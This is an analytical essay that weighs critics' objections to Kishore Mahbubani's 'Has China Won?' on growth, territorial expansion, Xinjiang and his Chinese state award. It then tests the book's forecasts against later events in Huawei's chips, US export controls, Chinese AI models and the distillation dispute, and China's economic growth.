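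This objection matters more than the others for Mahbubani's forecast, which depends on China's continued growth. It has little to do with sympathy for Beijing, because a writer hostile to China could leave out the same things to make the country look more threatening.

Mahbubani bases his reply on growth rates and population. In the May 2020 interview, he said that if China kept growing at 7.5% a year and America at 2.5%, "the laws of mathematics" would make China number one. With 1.4 billion people, China would need an income per head of only $30,000 to have an economy twice the size of America's at the time.

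Mahbubani's multiplication is right, but the critics dispute the growth rate. China's official figure for 2019 was already down to about 6%. Starting from roughly $10,000, income per person would reach $30,000 in about 15 years at 7.5% annual growth, but would take 28 years at 4%, and America would be growing in the meantime. China could still overtake America at a modest pace, but an ageing workforce and heavy debts directly affect how long that takes, so Mahbubani needed to discuss them.

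### The South China Sea and expansion

Mahbubani maintains that China is not an expansionist power. According to Doğanlar's summary, Mahbubani's historical evidence is that China had the world's strongest navy before Spain and Portugal colonised the Americas but did not use it for conquest, and that Europeans took Australia although China was much closer.

Mahbubani's examples are of restraint overseas. Farry replies that the indigenous peoples of Tibet, Xinjiang, Mongolia and Taiwan would disagree, and most of those places lie on China's land borders. The Qing dynasty conquered Xinjiang in the eighteenth century, so China expanded more by land than by sea. Prospect's reviewer similarly objects that Mahbubani's phrase "antimilitary DNA" is hard to reconcile with Mao Zedong's career as a guerrilla fighter.

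The reviewer for China Books Review says that Mahbubani blames the American navy for China's militarisation of islands in the South China Sea and glosses over China's disputes with its neighbours. Mahbubani's answer, Roy's account of Xi's offer, does not address the neighbours' claims. Swamy, by contrast, thinks Mahbubani does find fault with China there, and wishes he had gone on to discuss other regions.

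### The exchange on Xinjiang

China has held hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people, in camps in Xinjiang. According to China Books Review, Mahbubani argues that America's criminal justice system and its presence in the Middle East are greater human rights violations. In May 2020, an interviewer asked him whether he took a position on Xinjiang.

Mahbubani first answered that the United States and other Western countries had written a letter of concern and that no Muslim country had signed it, although he granted that many of the concerns were "absolutely valid". According to a correction added to the interview, 22 countries, most of them European, made the protest in July 2019, and the United States was not among them.

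The interviewer suggested that Muslim governments might have felt intimidated by China. Mahbubani replied that even Saudi Arabia, an American ally, had not signed. But Saudi Arabia sells China a lot of oil, which gave it its own reason to stay silent.

When asked whether he meant that America should mind its own business, Mahbubani said that he gives Xinjiang four pages in the book, and he compared how the United States and China had responded to terrorism. The United States invaded Afghanistan and Iraq, and dropped 26,000 bombs on seven countries in Barack Obama's last year as president. He believed it had killed more innocent Muslims than China. He called the Xinjiang camps a "different method" of dealing with radicals and proposed waiting ten years to see the results.

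The comparison supports one of his points, that many people outside the West will not accept moral instruction from Washington. It does not settle whether the camps are wrong, because China could be guilty of a serious abuse even if America had committed a worse one. Waiting ten years would not settle it either, because by then we might know whether there had been fewer attacks, but not whether the people in the camps had done anything to justify locking them up.

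Finally, he compared the camps to America's internment of Japanese Americans in the Second World War, adding, "I'm not saying it's right." But the United States formally apologised for the internment in 1988 and compensated the survivors, so the comparison is a reason to condemn the camps.

Mahbubani may only have meant to explain why governments under threat behave as they do. But when he writes about America he also judges it, applying Rawls's test of justice and concluding that the country fails. In this interview he offered no comparable judgement of China, even when asked for one, which is strong evidence for the charge that he scrutinises the two countries unequally.

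### Recognition from Beijing

Chinese state media took an early interest in the book. In *Up to the job*, published in China Daily, Moody (2020) introduced it as an argument that the Communist Party is "a stabilizing influence in an uncertain world". That is an odd summary of a book mostly about American strategy, though it shows what a state newspaper found useful in it.

The Orchid Award followed on 20 November 2026. The state-run China International Communications Group founded the award, and the head of the Communist Party's Publicity Department spoke at the ceremony, according to Global Times' *China honors international contributors to cultural exchange* (2026). The awards also help promote the Global Civilization Initiative, a Chinese government programme for exchange between cultures. Mahbubani told Xinhua that the initiative was "timely and necessary".

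Mahbubani received one of three Outstanding Achievement Awards. The others went to the British film director Malcolm Clarke and to Alyson Annan, who coaches China's women's hockey team, as Wang Ziteng reported in *Third Orchid Awards honor 10 intl contributors to cultural exchange* (2026). Annan probably did not win for her views on American primacy, so Mahbubani's award may not be an endorsement of his.

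The award shows that Chinese officials value Mahbubani's work and that he is comfortable accepting an honour from them, which readers may reasonably bear in mind when he praises Chinese policy. It has no bearing on whether his arguments are correct, and it is not evidence that he wrote the book to please Beijing, since the award did not exist until 2022, two years after the book came out.

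## How the forecasts compare with events since 2020

### Huawei and Chinese chips

When *Has China Won?* appeared, the US Entity List had already cut Huawei off from American suppliers, but the company could still design its own chips and have TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, manufacture them. Six weeks later, in May 2020, the US Commerce Department required a licence for any chip that a factory made to Huawei's designs with American tools, wherever the factory was. In August it extended the rule to chips that other companies had designed. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September.

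Huawei survived the sanctions. Its revenue fell by 29% in 2021, to 637 billion yuan, partly because it had sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor. By 2024 revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan, close to the 891 billion of 2020. The Mate 60 Pro came out in August 2023 with a Chinese-made chip, and the next flagship phone used 33 Chinese components and only five foreign ones, according to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

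The Mate 60 Pro also gives an idea of the delay. Chip makers name each generation of their technology in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same space. SMIC, China's leading chip maker, made the phone's 7-nanometre processor. TSMC had made 7-nanometre chips for Huawei in 2018 and 5-nanometre ones in 2020, so the Mate 60 Pro had a less advanced chip than the model Huawei sold three years earlier.

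In October 2022 the US government extended its controls from one company to all of China, barring sales of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips. It tightened the rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024, when it added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip's processor.

In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI compared Huawei's output with that of Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. It converted both into equivalents of the H100, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

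| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Peak speed of a flagship chip, in petaflops | 2 | 13.5 |
| Total output, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and much of it depends on foreign parts. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half use a slower kind of memory, and the rest need foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

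These figures come from a model, and Huawei looks better on some other measures. Its AI chip output has nearly doubled in a year, from 800,000 in 2025. Its chips are also cheaper, and they may equal Nvidia's on memory speed per dollar. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward its next training chip by nine months, while admitting that it could not meet demand. Huawei had recently raised the price of one AI chip by 60%, The Straits Times reported in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

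Mahbubani and his co-authors forecast that China would build a complete chip industry but gave no date, so the forecast can't have failed yet. The main missing piece is a machine that prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Chinese engineers finished a prototype in early 2025, but it had not made a working chip when the economics writer Noah Smith discussed it in Asia Times. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

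Mahbubani's claim that China's share of "the semiconductor market" rose from 10% to 50% is easiest to defend if he meant the AI chips that Chinese firms buy. Nvidia had 90% of that market before US export controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reported that Huawei was on course for the largest share that year and expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion. But Huawei's larger share is partly due to Washington stopping Nvidia from selling its best chips in China.

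### Whether other countries went along

In January 2020 Britain resisted American pressure and decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks, but it reversed that decision on 14 July. Operators could buy no new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and had to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The British government's main reason was the American chip rule of May. Its cyber security agency thought the rule would force Huawei to switch to unfamiliar chips, whose safety the agency could not vouch for. Mahbubani had criticised America for acting without its allies. In this case America did act alone, and Britain followed because the rule had made Huawei a riskier supplier.

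The Netherlands and Japan mattered more for chips because their companies make machines that no Chinese firm can yet match. Both governments reached an understanding with Washington in January 2023. Japan's restrictions on 23 kinds of equipment took effect that July and the Dutch licensing rules that September, and both countries later tightened them. Chan and colleagues predicted in September 2023 that chip-producing countries would stop cooperating with Washington, but the two most important had just begun restricting exports and have continued to do so.

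The controls still left a lot of trade open. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, partly because Chinese factories were stocking up on older models before the Dutch rules took effect. CSIS writes that Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get two million AI chip components from TSMC. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* treats the difference as a sign of smuggling.

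Mahbubani's co-authored forecast was wrong about how governments would act but partly right about commerce. It also did not allow for Washington wavering. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a chip almost six times as powerful as the H20 that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Shipments then stalled while the companies waited for regulators.

### Generative AI

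DeepSeek's success in January 2025 depended on American chips. The company reported that it had trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 export controls and could legally sell it to China until October 2023. DeepSeek's engineers used these chips very efficiently, which supports Mahbubani's warning against underestimating China. But V3 is poor evidence that China could do without American chips. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the chip embargo was a bigger problem for him than money.

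DeepSeek later tried to train a successor, R2, on Huawei's chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its finished models, which is easier than training new ones. Leading Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia's chips, The Straits Times reported.

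On Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, the most capable model was always American from 2023 to the end of 2025, and the best Chinese model trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The gap seemed to shrink on 16 July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that K3 beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at one kind of coding, but the newsletter Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put the remaining gap at perhaps three to five months.

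That is close to another estimate from Epoch AI, which found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The best open-weight models are Chinese. Park (2026) reported in South Korea's ETNews that an updated version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked fourth on a widely used index in October, three points behind the top American model.

The size of the gap between Chinese and American AI models depends on what the test measures. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Mahbubani was right to expect that American restrictions would not leave China far behind in AI, but "parity", his word for DeepSeek's position in 2025, is too strong for late 2026.

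### How Chinese developers stayed close

China's AI models are months behind even though its chips are years behind. According to Epoch AI, about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. Better engineering partly explains why China's models aren't further behind, but Chinese developers have also had three ways around their shortage of computing power.

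Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Developers can also rent Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably to train its models, according to ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

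The remaining method is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 and had switched access methods to avoid detection. The Next Web reported that on 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

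It is unclear from the accusations how much distillation helped. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in mid-July. If Moonshot first had access to Fable in June, it could have used Fable's answers late in training but not to build most of K3. An unnamed American official told Reuters in November that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese companies could follow American ones closely for years but would find it hard to overtake them through distillation.

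Under a US rule of 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will give "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in the government's unit of processing performance, which works out at about 760 H100 chips. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the rule covers any serious attempt to train one. It also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil.

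Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had already missed its November target for a new flagship model, partly because American companies had got better at blocking distillation. Yet that same week it released a smaller model and said a new design let it match models about three times its size.

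Moonshot's estimate is for a complete cut-off, which may not happen. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until February 2027 to get a licence. Moonshot might also be exaggerating the damage to win sympathy, though a developer courting investors and customers has as much reason to play it down.

### The growth arithmetic

In 2020, Mahbubani expected China's economy to overtake America's but gave no date. His growth rates of 7.5% a year for China and 2.5% for America imply that the two economies would be equal in around 2028. China's economy was about two thirds the size of America's in 2019, so it had to grow by a factor of 1.5 relative to America's. At his rates it would gain by a factor of 1.075 ÷ 1.025, or about 1.049, each year, so catching up would take ln 1.5 ÷ ln 1.049, or about eight and a half years.

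| | Mahbubani's example | Average, 2019 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China's growth per year | 7.5% | about 4.8% |
| America's growth per year | 2.5% | about 2.4% |
| Equal size, counting from 2019 | around 2028 | around 2037 |

Mahbubani's forecasts about America were almost exactly right. China's growth fell short of his forecast because of pandemic lockdowns and a property slump that began in 2021. Several reviewers had warned him about property.

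Even the later date is too early if we measure both economies in dollars, as Mahbubani did. At the growth rates in the table, China's economy should have reached about 77% of the size of America's by 2025. It was worth about $19.5 trillion that year and America's nearly $31 trillion, so the ratio was about 63%, lower than in 2019. Over those six years, American prices had risen by roughly a quarter and Chinese prices by much less, and the yuan had lost a little value against the dollar. At the same average growth rates, and with no further shift in prices or the exchange rate, China would need about 20 more years to catch up.

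Mahbubani's other threshold, a Chinese income per head of $17,000, has also moved. Because America's economy had grown, China would have needed about $22,000 per head in 2025 to match it. The actual figure was about $14,000.

China's economy has been larger than that of the United States for about a decade when measured by purchasing power, which adjusts for most things costing less in China. A defender of Mahbubani could cite this measure. It is a good way to compare what the two countries can produce at home, including how many ships or engineers a government can afford, but market exchange rates matter more for buying foreign chips and machines. Mahbubani also predicted an overtaking that was still to come, and China's economy was further from it in 2025 than when he made the prediction.

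None of this tells us much about the chip controls, because the property slump began before October 2022 and had other causes.

### Did the controls fail, or work?

The best case that the controls failed starts with Chinese developers, who are a few months behind after four years of restrictions and give away models that anyone can run. The controls have also given Huawei customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia. When those customers find faults in Huawei's software, Huawei can fix them and attract more customers, a cycle that Epoch AI thinks has only just begun. CSIS adds that China's share of the world memory chip market rose from almost nothing to 5% in five years, and that China publishes twice as many papers on chip design and production as America does. CSIS calls the controls "at best a short-term palliative".

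Mahbubani and his co-authors also expected the controls to shrink American research budgets, because they thought no other market could replace China. Nvidia's research spending instead rose from $7.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later, as American companies bought every AI chip it could supply. Other American firms did lose Chinese sales, but another market for the chips at the centre of the dispute emerged within months.

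The opposing case, that the controls work, rests on computing power. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's total at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Smith, in Asia Times, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that without chip exports or smuggling, America would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted sales of H200 chips would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. On this view, Chinese models stayed close to American ones because chips got past the controls, so the remedy is to enforce them.

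Smith also argues that if the controls helped China's chip industry, Beijing would welcome them instead of asking Washington to lift them. This argument is weaker, because a government can object to a measure that hurts its companies today even if it will make them more independent in ten years.

These two cases conflict less than they seem to, because people use "failed" and "worked" to describe different effects. A single good Chinese model or phone is enough to show that the controls did not stop China, but that evidence doesn't settle whether they slowed China or spurred it to build more of its own technology. Both could be true if Chinese developers have less computing power now and will have better domestic suppliers later.

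Nobody can observe either effect directly, because that would require comparing China with a China that had been free to buy any chip since 2022. The gap between Huawei's output and Nvidia's does not measure either effect, since without the controls Chinese developers would probably have kept buying most of their chips from Nvidia, and Huawei might be making fewer than it does now. Comparing China before and after October 2022 is also unreliable, because ChatGPT came out less than eight weeks after the controls began and changed the demand for AI chips everywhere.

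China came to dominate batteries and electric cars without an American embargo, and it had made chips a priority years before the export controls. The comparison with other industries is rough, but it suggests Beijing would have tried hard to develop its own chips even without the controls, although private Chinese companies might have been slower to stop buying Nvidia's.

The best evidence comes from individual companies, because we can sometimes see what they wanted to do and what prevented them. DeepSeek wanted to train R2 on Huawei's chips and could not. This is good evidence that it needed the American chips Washington was restricting. If Moonshot's releases do slow to one a year, that will also be evidence, but harder to interpret, because American companies were making distillation more difficult in the same months that Washington closed off the overseas data centres.
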